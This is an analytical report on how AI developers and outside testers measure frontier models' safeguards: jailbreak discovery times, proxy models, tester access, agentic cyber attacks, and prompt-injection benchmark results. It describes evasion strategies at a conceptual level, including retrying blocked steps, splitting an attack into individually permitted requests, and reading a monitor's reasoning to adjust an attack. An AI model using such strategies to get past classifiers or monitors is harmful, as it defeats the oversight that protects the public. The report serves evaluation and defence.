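Those mistakes matter a good deal in Anthropic's design because the probe comes first and passes on only what it flags. If Fable 5's probe misses a type of request that the Opus 4.8 probe catches, the shared classifier never examines it. Fable 5's probe could equally catch requests that the Opus 4.8 probe misses, which would make Fable 5 safer than its stand-in. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by running the same recorded attacks through both probes and publishing how often they agree, but its robustness section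 doesn't include this comparison.

The two models may also differ in what they refuse on their own. Their rates of harmless responses to ordinary harmful requests were close in Anthropic's single-turn tests, at 97.5% for Opus 4.8 and 97.1% for Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5. But those tests don't include determined attackers, and a stronger model may understand a disguised request that a weaker one does not.

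The largest known difference is in ability. In a test without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for Firefox vulnerabilities in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A weaker stand-in could make safeguards look effective by failing at tasks it was unable to do anyway. To avoid this, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when Opus 4.8 failed, the safeguards were the likely reason.

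Tests on Opus 4.8 cannot cover tasks that only the stronger Fable 5 could complete, and those tasks are the main reason to worry about its release. The damage from a breach may also differ, because if Trajectory Labs' Firefox technique carried over to Fable 5, an attacker would have a much more capable assistant than the testers had.

A jailbreak that works on the stand-in is therefore worth trying on the real product at once. A failed attempt on the stand-in is weaker evidence about the real product, and Anthropic lists the difference between the probes as one limit on its confidence in the bounty results. UK AISI and the unnamed partner both worked with Fable 5's final cyber safeguards, so their findings should count for more than the same findings on Opus 4.8.

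### How much the testers could see

Testers may also attack a version that differs from the public product because the developer has removed some protections or given them more access. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before reaching a verdict. OpenAI switched off some protections, including the system that bans accounts.

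A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see which part of an attack triggered it and change that part, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal and has to guess the cause. Switching off one layer also lets a tester find a weakness in the next that would otherwise stay hidden until the first layer failed.

Over the summer, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain classifiers. UK AISI also tested the product end to end and found configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Testers who examined only the model, or only a classifier, would have been unlikely to find these faults.

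This much help makes a successful attack weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same, but it makes a failed attack more reassuring than a failure by someone with an ordinary account. Late in the 2025 work, UK AISI could still find universal attacks on the full moderation system, but these required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags during development. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have detected a real attacker during that process and that it would eventually have banned them.

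This is a fair argument, but it depends on how hard it is to come back after a ban. In its later analysis of threats to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considers users who spread harmful work over several sessions and accounts, and attackers who take over a trusted customer's account. Someone with a supply of new accounts could keep trying after being flagged many times. Finding a jailbreak is also the only stage that takes so much effort, because whoever finds it can then pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

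The same considerations apply to UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' real-time labels, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.5 test omits what UK AISI could see, so readers cannot make even a rough adjustment for its access.

Giving testers deeper access can also make the tested version differ more from the released one. In 2025, UK AISI worked partly on prototypes and on custom configurations that OpenAI had built for particular tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special API endpoint that mirrors the product's behaviour and also shows the monitor's reasoning. This is a sensible compromise as long as the endpoint matches the product accurately. The configuration issue with GPT-5.5 shows that a version prepared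 for testers can contain errors, and a short final test on the public product would help catch them.

### Changes after release

In 2025, CAISI red-teamed the released version of ChatGPT Agent, after using early access from OpenAI to learn how the system was built. It found two new security vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of the system's other protections. By combining them with a prompt injection, it got past those protections in about half of its attempts. The attack could have given an outsider remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session.

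CAISI tested the released version, which had already been available to the public with the flaw. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day of CAISI's report, so the finding then described a version no longer in use.

Safeguards change more often than models do. Anthropic warns that it updates its classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and that these safeguards vary between products. It therefore calls its harmful-request results for Fable 5 a snapshot from early June 2026. A card's results can be out of date even if the model's name and weights stay the same.

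The name can also cover more than one model. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, people using ChatGPT Work and its coding product, Codex, stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month and states that the August models have the same safeguards, but the same safeguards can perform differently on a changed model, especially where a classifier reads the model's activations. UK AISI's published jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 date from before the July launch, so a reader who wants to apply them to the August models needs evidence that someone repeated the tests.

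## What the hours taken to find a jailbreak measure

Outside experts who attack a frontier model's safeguards nearly always succeed eventually. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A yes-or-no result therefore can't distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one, so UK AISI also records how long its experts needed, which gives at least a rough comparison.

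An attacker who needs a week of skilled work to find a jailbreak may give up, choose a weaker model or lose their account before finishing. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI accepts that any model built on deep learning is likely to have some universal jailbreaks. It aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them, but doesn't specify how many hours that means.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

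UK AISI's best-known figures come from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack against the earlier model. Breaking the later model's safeguards took over seven hours of expert effort and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI reports that this took about 40 times as long, and that the two attacks performed similarly once the testers had them.

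The ratio compares two kinds of work. The seven hours include the time spent inventing an attack, but the 10 minutes exclude whatever time someone else spent inventing the public one. The change from a public attack to a new one is better evidence of progress than the ratio, because anyone could have looked up the first attack. That change would still matter if the new attack had taken three hours.

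*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release of 18 December 2025, calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. UK AISI names neither the models nor their developers, so the two may have come from different companies, and the figure doesn't establish that one company's new model was 40 times harder to break than its old one. The institute also picked this pair to illustrate significant progress, and it adds that progress was much more limited for some systems and for domains other than biological misuse.

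Both figures measure how long it took to make the model comply with harmful requests at a high rate. UK AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The newer figures, from 2026, are for cybersecurity. UK AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and often only hours in each round of testing GPT-5.6. The six-hour figure and the earlier seven-hour figure come from tests in different domains, and the domain alone can change the time enormously, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline.

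### Differences between domains and developers

In his December 2025 talk, Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the 40-fold difference between the two models above. A card that gives a time without the domain therefore omits information readers need to interpret the result.

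This is partly because developers build some safeguards for a single domain. A monitoring model that looks for dangerous biology won't stop a request for help with fraud. UK AISI adds that a domain with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, since a developer can block more requests there without disrupting ordinary customers. Coverage is uneven even within a domain, and UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

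Davies thinks this explains why people often post toxic output from a model on social media soon after its launch, even though its card describes it as robust. The card and the posts can both be accurate, because the card's best results may concern the few domains in which the developer invested most.

If Davies's "other" harms included cybersecurity, the difference between his 10 minutes and the six hours for GPT-5.5 suggests that at least one developer has since strengthened its cyber safeguards a good deal. This is only a plausible reading, because Davies didn't list the categories or name the model.

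Times also vary between developers. Of the latest models at the time of the talk, some took Davies's team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. UK AISI also found very different times when it compared two recent models on biological misuse. It attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it chooses to protect most strongly. A developer's good result on its flagship model may therefore not apply to a cheaper model launched alongside it.

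Open-weight models are even easier to break, by a factor of 15 according to the summary published with Davies's talk. UK AISI measured similar times for open-weight models and the less well-defended closed ones, so keeping weights private gives little protection unless the developer also invests in safeguards.

To test whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak, UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected from a public contest run with Gray Swan. A linear fit to the GPQA scores explained under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says more capable models did slightly better, but he considers the effect small beside the gains from targeted investment.

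The R² is based on attack success rates, not hours, and GPQA is only one measure of capability, which Davies calls "flawed". Still, the result is good reason to reject the argument that a new model must be safer because it is more intelligent. Capability can even help the attacker. If a model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, the attacker and the model can use it to hold a conversation that the monitor can't follow.

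### What else changes the time

All of UK AISI's times are for experts. The institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it gives no estimate. Experts also vary in experience, so safeguards that take six hours to break for a team that does this for a living may be stronger than safeguards that take 20 hours for a team new to the work.

Testers reuse attacks they developed on earlier models. The four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards had worked with OpenAI before, and OpenAI says that collaborating over several launches lets testers learn its policies and refine their methods. This makes them better testers, but it also shortens the time they take to find a jailbreak, for reasons unrelated to the new model. Davies has also seen attackers at UK AISI develop more sophisticated methods whenever the defenders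 made progress.

If testers take six hours to find a jailbreak in one model and six hours in the next, the safeguards may have improved while the testers improved just as fast. The developer could then fairly claim that the new model is harder to jailbreak with the old methods. But for a release decision, it matters more that a criminal with up-to-date methods would face no more work than before.

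Automation makes hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, a tester might spend 20 minutes starting a search that runs overnight. The tester could report the 20 minutes or the whole night, or add the months that colleagues spent building the tool.

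Computing time has similar problems. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU. The figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. OpenAI reported 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, but this doesn't mean that Astra had less testing, because the Astra estimate is partial and OpenAI's newer attackers use computing more efficiently.

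Testers also find jailbreaks faster when they have deeper access. During the outside tests of Astra, OpenAI told testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, so they could concentrate on the weak points.

Cards seldom state when the count of hours starts. It could start with the first message to the model, or earlier, when the testers begin reading about the system and writing their tools. "Six hours" could also mean one person working for six hours or five people working at the same time for six hours, which is 30 hours of labour.

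The reported time depends just as much on when testers stop the clock. For its comparisons between developers and domains, UK AISI timed its experts until they had a strong universal jailbreak, meaning one that produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A tester who stops at the first forbidden answer will report a much shorter time for the same product. In the Astra tests, OpenAI first checked whether a technique unlocked material that its policies prohibit, and then whether the model could still do the work properly. Testers need extra time to produce a jailbreak that passes both checks.

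An estimate of how long it takes to find a jailbreak should include the hours spent by teams that ran out of time without finding one. Suppose four teams each have 10 hours. One succeeds after three hours, another after seven, and the other two are still trying at the end. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, we can estimate the average time needed by dividing all the hours worked by the number of successes, which gives (3 + 7 + 10 + 10) / 2 = 15 hours. Averaging only the two successful attempts gives five hours, a third of that estimate, and makes the safeguards look weaker than they are because it leaves out the other teams' 20 hours.

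### How much a single success can establish

Even if two teams have the same skill and access, one may find a jailbreak sooner by luck. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours, but an equally good team starting from scratch might have needed two hours or 30. A decision-maker would like to know the mean time over many such teams, written here as θ.

The simplest assumption is that a team's chance of success in the next hour never changes, however long it has already worked. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution. The probability that a team finds a jailbreak within t hours is:

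P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

Here T is the team's discovery time and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A 95% interval for θ leaves out the values that would make the observed six hours too surprising. At the lower limit, a team would have only a 2.5% chance of needing six hours or more:

e^(−6/θ) = 0.025, so θ = 6 / 3.689 ≈ 1.6 hours

At the upper limit, a team would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding within six hours:

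1 − e^(−6/θ) = 0.025, so θ = 6 / 0.0253 ≈ 237 hours

The best single estimate is still six hours, but the result is compatible with safeguards that last anywhere from under two hours to almost six working weeks on average. Someone deciding on a release would probably treat those two extremes very differently.

More discoveries narrow the interval quickly. If n discoveries took S hours in total, the interval's limits are 2S divided by the 97.5th and the 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If five teams each found a jailbreak independently and averaged six hours, S would be 30 and the interval would run from about 2.9 to 18.5 hours. A developer that hires several firms could learn much more by asking each to start separately and record its time.

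The same assumption also lets us check UK AISI's 40-fold difference. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes. With one discovery on each side, the interval for the true ratio runs from 42 divided by 39 to 42 multiplied by 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. From the times alone, we can say that the later model was probably harder to break, but not by how much. UK AISI's wider experience and the need for a new attack also support real progress, so the case for it is stronger than this calculation alone.

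The exponential assumption omits several things that can affect how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Testers usually begin with attacks they already know, so success may be most likely in the first few minutes, as with UK AISI's 10-minute result. If those attacks fail, the chance of success drops, though it may rise again as the team learns how the safeguards respond. Some safeguards may have no weakness that a given team could find, in which case the mean time to success is not finite. The developer may also fix a weakness during the test.

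The interval from 1.6 to 237 hours accounts only for chance variation among teams with the same skill, tools, access and definition of success as the one that succeeded. The uncertainty about an unknown criminal is wider, so the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty after one success.

Counting attempts avoids some of these problems. In its multi-turn tests of Astra without the production safeguards, OpenAI gave automated attackers a budget of n attempts and counted the model as passing only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would pass a 100-attempt test only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). Unlike a single discovery time, pass rates for several budgets show how protection declines as attackers keep trying.

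### After someone shares the technique

The hours taken to find a jailbreak measure how long the first attacker has to search. Anyone who gets the technique afterwards can skip that search. For example, UK AISI's expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model because someone else had already published an attack.

Suppose a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and 10 minutes to copy. If the finder shares it with 99 other people, the group spends 23.5 hours in total, an average of about 14 minutes each. The seven-hour figure is still correct, but it describes only the person who found the jailbreak.

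How much effort sharing a jailbreak saves other people depends on the technique. A text that works when pasted into any conversation would spread easily. A method that needs custom software, or an expert's judgement at each step, would not help most novices even with instructions. A tester could measure this by giving the finished jailbreak to people who had no part in finding it and timing how long they take to use it. A model card with both this time and the time taken to find the jailbreak would be much more useful than one with only the time taken to find it.

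The other missing quantity is how long a shared technique keeps working. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate new jailbreaks. If the company learns of a technique and blocks it within a day, few people may have time to use it. A technique shared only in a private group could keep working for months. Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

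A delay can still be useful. UK AISI expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to fall over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually become cheap whatever the leading companies do. Strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer". The hours taken to find a jailbreak are only loosely related to the length of this buffer, which also depends on how fast the jailbreak spreads and how soon the developer blocks it. A jailbreak that took 100 hours to find could end the delay in an afternoon if it spread before the developer noticed.

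### How long testers get before a release

Longer testing periods give testers a better chance of finding what a determined attacker would find later. Suppose the time a team needs to find a jailbreak is exponentially distributed, with an average of 40 working hours. A team with one 40-hour week then has a 63% chance of finding it, so more than a third of week-long tests would miss it. With three weeks, the chance of finding it rises to 95%.

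The recorded testing periods vary widely. UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, roughly two months before ChatGPT Agent came out in July and three before GPT-5 in August. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026, but had the updated launch candidates for only the last seven. UK AISI reportedly had no time with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026.

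SecureBio got its most important result by running a fixed benchmark, which takes a predictable amount of time. Nobody can predict how long it will take to invent a new jailbreak, so a week that is long enough for a benchmark may be far too short for an open-ended attack.

Developers sometimes leave out how long testers searched. OpenAI, for example, reports that the four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria, but its account of their work doesn't include how many days or hours they spent.

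Critics of short testing periods worry that launch dates, rather than testers' needs, determine how much outsiders can find. OpenAI's nearest answer is that much of its outside testing continues from one launch to the next. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes UK AISI's involvement as an ongoing programme not tied to a single release. Testers who already know the system don't have to spend their first days learning how it works.

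This is a good answer for the parts of the safeguards that stay the same, but a weaker one for those the developer changes shortly before launch. A familiar team may also keep looking where it succeeded before, so a developer should bring in some newcomers and give them more time.

A developer can also delay the launch to allow time for safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether outside testers got any of the extra time.

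OpenAI also continues red-teaming after release, without a deadline. This can find weaknesses that a shorter round of testing missed, and the company can then fix them. But these results come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

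## Attacks on agents: from a single answer to a completed task

Two jailbreaks that each took six hours to find can differ enormously in what they give the attacker. One might produce a single forbidden answer, while the other gets the model to carry out an entire attack with its own tools. An attacker who has only the answer needs much more skill, because they still have to do the rest of the work themselves.

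### UK AISI's attack on Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes UK AISI's own account of testing the final cyber safeguards. UK AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours, but it worked only on single-turn questions. After about two more days, the testers had extended it to longer conversations with tool use, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long task. UK AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model (which Anthropic later withdrew for a time), and thought the changes might let the attack succeed on long tasks too.

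UK AISI cautions that the time and effort do not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others, and are not directly comparable with its other tests, because the results were interim, came from a "compressed testing window", and required the team to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Comparing these few hours with the six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore does not show that Anthropic's safeguards were weaker. The adapted methods and the short window may even have opposite effects, since adapting methods makes an attack take longer, but a short window can end the test before the attackers have got as far as they could.

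The card's executive summary is more reassuring. In it, Anthropic writes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and the summary's paragraph on cybersecurity does not mention UK AISI. As far as anyone knew in June, that description was fair for complete long tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that took a few hours and worked on single questions.

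Anthropic had also said it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". They fell short of that standard on single questions. Whether they met it on agentic tasks depends on whether a few malicious steps count as a break, and Anthropic does not define what the classifiers have to prevent. UK AISI's account also omits how accurate the answers were and what share of its questions the model answered.

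### Why long tasks are harder to extract

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the safeguards let each step through with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the whole attack gets through is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

Safeguards that miss nine harmful steps out of ten would therefore still stop the complete attack about 88% of the time.

Now suppose the attacker can go back after a block and try the same step once more. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of completing all 20 steps becomes:

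(1 − 0.01)^20 = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

One retry per step raises the attacker's chance of success from 12% to 82%. The Fable 5 bounty did not let participants rewind a conversation and retry, so it was an easier test for the safeguards than an attacker with a script would be.

With enough retries, an attacker can get past even strict safeguards. If each step of a 20-step task gets through only one time in five, the chance of completing the task without a block is about one in 100 trillion. If the attacker can try each step up to 20 times, the chance of completing it rises to about 79%, but the attacker would run into roughly 80 blocks on the way. Rewinding the conversation after each block removes the block from the conversation but not from the developer's records, so account monitoring could still catch an attacker the classifiers failed to stop.

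Both calculations assume independence, but in real attacks the outcomes of different steps, or of repeated tries at one step, can be correlated. If an attacker finds a disguise that consistently gets past the classifier, all 20 steps may pass, and the chance of completing the attack could be close to 90% instead of 12%. A good universal jailbreak has this effect, which is why it was so serious that UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked in agentic settings. Retries help less than the formula predicts if the classifier blocks a step for a stable reason, because the same request will fail again and the attacker has to find a different approach.

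An attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards may also fall as the task goes on. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the type of safeguards Fable 5 uses, and found that the classifiers reacted both to risky keywords and to the overall pattern of the operation once enough pieces had appeared together. A classifier has much more evidence by step 15 than at step 2. This could explain why UK AISI got through several steps but did not complete tasks, although the institute does not give a reason.

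Each new turn in a conversation can also give the attacker another chance. VentureBeat reports that in Promptfoo's independent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn scenarios.

For these reasons, a refusal rate for separate requests cannot be converted into a completion rate for tasks. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is a share of requests, and it could be consistent with almost no completed attacks or with many, depending on how the failures cluster and how often an attacker can retry. OpenAI also says in the card's overview that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories" (longer sequences of steps). That is the right property to claim, but the overview gives no completion rate to support it.

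### Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic tests task completion directly with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. In each run, the attacker tries to make another model complete one short cyber task. It has up to 400 turns and can rewind after a block.

Anthropic reports completion rates of about 5% for Fable 5, 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Both Opus models had their normal safeguards. The attacker and the tasks were the same, so the gap is good evidence that Fable 5's protections were much stronger than the earlier models'.

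The improvement probably came from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. In a separate test without the additional safeguards or any jailbreak, Anthropic gave models acting as coding agents 61 plainly malicious requests, ten times each. Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, refused 90% of them, while Opus 4.8 refused 95%. Mythos 5 refused 86% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Without the classifiers, a user would therefore get help with some harmful tasks just by asking.

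A 5% completion rate is a better result after as many as 400 turns than after one message, and Anthropic doesn't regard it as a significant weakness. The tasks in the set are simple, which gives a classifier fewer steps at which to catch the attacker, so the rate for long attacks may well be lower. But the attacker was an older and less capable model than its target, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

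Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a revised version of the test. The tasks include ransomware, large-scale data theft, the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and self-replication. Each one runs in a closed environment, where an automatic check determines whether the attacker reached the goal. This check is more reliable than judging how harmful the text looks, because a conversation can sound alarming without producing anything that works.

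For the revision, Anthropic dropped two tasks, added seven, and ran the whole set eight times per model. It also improved the grader used to find runs that pass the check by cheating. Because of these changes, new scores can't be compared with the old 5%, so Anthropic reran Fable 5 and two other models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Like UK AISI, Trajectory Labs found that single answers were easier to get past Fable 5's safeguards than completed tasks. It spent roughly five days using UK AISI's automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and got some single-turn responses and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

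Trajectory Labs' main success, the Firefox exploit, used a custom harness and many repeated attempts. The testers needed five days to adapt it to the launch safeguards, though some of that time may have been due to the limits of the stand-in model, Opus 4.8, which seldom completes a Firefox exploit even without safeguards. The firm also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these did not work on other tasks, so someone who wanted a different result would probably have had to redo much of the work.

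The firm spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the firm never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The firm did report 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and excluded one because the model had only found and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into requests that were individually defensive or educational. They never revealed the target or the overall aim to the model, and the safeguards blocked requests that did state the aim. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only by using a second, less capable model to supply the critical parts that weaponized the material.

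The 20-step calculation doesn't apply to this kind of attack, because the policy allows every step. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time has nothing to block. To stop the attack, a developer has to connect requests that arrive separately. OpenAI has worked on this for GPT-6 Astra by improving how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. It has also widened the context its monitoring systems consider for high-risk users.

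Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If that is right, Fable 5.1 added almost nothing to the four exploits. Otherwise, an attacker can get much of the benefit of Fable 5.1's skill by requesting permitted pieces and having another model assemble them. Anthropic could test this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks on its own, but its account of the Trajectory Labs test includes no such comparison.

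### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

Prompt injection, which makes an agent work against its user, is most dangerous when the agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. One email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

In June, Anthropic reported results on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with UK AISI. It covers 19 scenarios in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to make an agent reveal secrets, produce prohibited content, take prohibited actions or pursue a different goal. Gray Swan draws the attacks from its public contests and prefers ones that have worked on several models. It measures how often an attacker has succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts.

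Anthropic reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% for Mythos 5 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. A card that reported only the single-attempt rate would not have shown this twofold difference.

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

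1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula's predictions can be far from what testers measure. In an older result, Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% success after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The attempts were not independent because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If 63% of the cases were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% were immune, the average single-attempt success rate would be 4.7%, which matches the measured rate. The attacker would have succeeded in 34% of the cases after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. This split reproduces the results almost exactly, though other splits might too. A company that wants to use an agent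 would therefore learn more from a list of the scenarios in which the agent failed than from the average.

If an attacker learns from each failure, the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, so applying the formula to the first attempt's success rate can instead underestimate the risk. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks cannot measure this effect.

A low attack success rate also offers less protection when an attack reaches many people. If a malicious email has a 0.1% chance of working on each agent and reaches 100,000 of them, the expected number of victims is 100. That average holds whether or not the attempts are independent, but if they are closely linked, the attacker may get no victims most of the time and a very large number occasionally. Most real malicious emails are probably weaker than the attacks Gray Swan selects, so the example gives a rough sense of scale,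 not a forecast.

### A newer benchmark

Claude models had come close to the best possible score on Agent Red Teaming, and Anthropic has since moved to Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan created the new benchmark with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Attackers try to make the agent do damage that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

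The edition in the September card contains 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Most of the successes came in computer use, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

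The comparison between companies is imperfect because the models may not have had equivalent protections. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard classifiers but without its protections against prompt injection. As far as Anthropic knows, the testers reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. The gap is wide enough that Claude's lead is probably real, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

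Scores on this benchmark also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 over the summer, The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September edition, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which is the most likely reason both rates more than doubled. It had also begun testing the models with Anthropic's fallback switched on, but this made no clear difference to the rates here. A reader who compared Opus 5's rate from one card with Fable 5.1's from the other would get the size of the improvement wrong.

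### Attackers that adapt

To test against attackers that improve, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, machine learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it on the new models. In coding, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and Shade trains directly against the test cases. For browsers, Anthropic has its own evaluation, with 110 environments and ten attempts at each.

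The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's September results and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which the model failed at least once. All three models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before answering. The probes are additional detectors that inspect incoming material for injected instructions.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
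| Coding, older attacker, no probes | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 34.09% (39 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Computer use, no probes | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Browser use, no probes | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |

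The first two rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9% to 57%. With the stronger attacker, Opus 5 went from the most robust of the three models to the least robust. A success rate thus depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and a card that reports one without explaining the attacker's strength is of little use.

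With probes on, only about one attempt in eight succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the bracketed counts show that the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker's results again show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 9.26% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 200 attempts nearly certain, but in nine scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

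Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a realistic opponent, because Gray Swan trains it on the same scenarios it will attack. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose the attempt. These are good reasons to treat 57% as pessimistic. But an attacker can sometimes practise on a copy of a popular product, so the figure may be less pessimistic for widely used agents.

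Browser-use results depend on which safeguards were tested. In the June card, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 was 29.7% without safeguards and 6.5% with the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time. An updated set reduced the rate to zero across 129 scenarios, but Anthropic was still planning to deploy that set when it published the card, so the zero did not describe the product at launch.

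In September, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the browser test with "auto mode" on. This setting combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions before it takes them, so an attack has to get past the probes when the agent reads it and the classifier when the agent tries to act on it. However, Anthropic reused attacks it had generated against the older Opus 4.7, so the result shows resistance to those earlier attacks, not to attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself.

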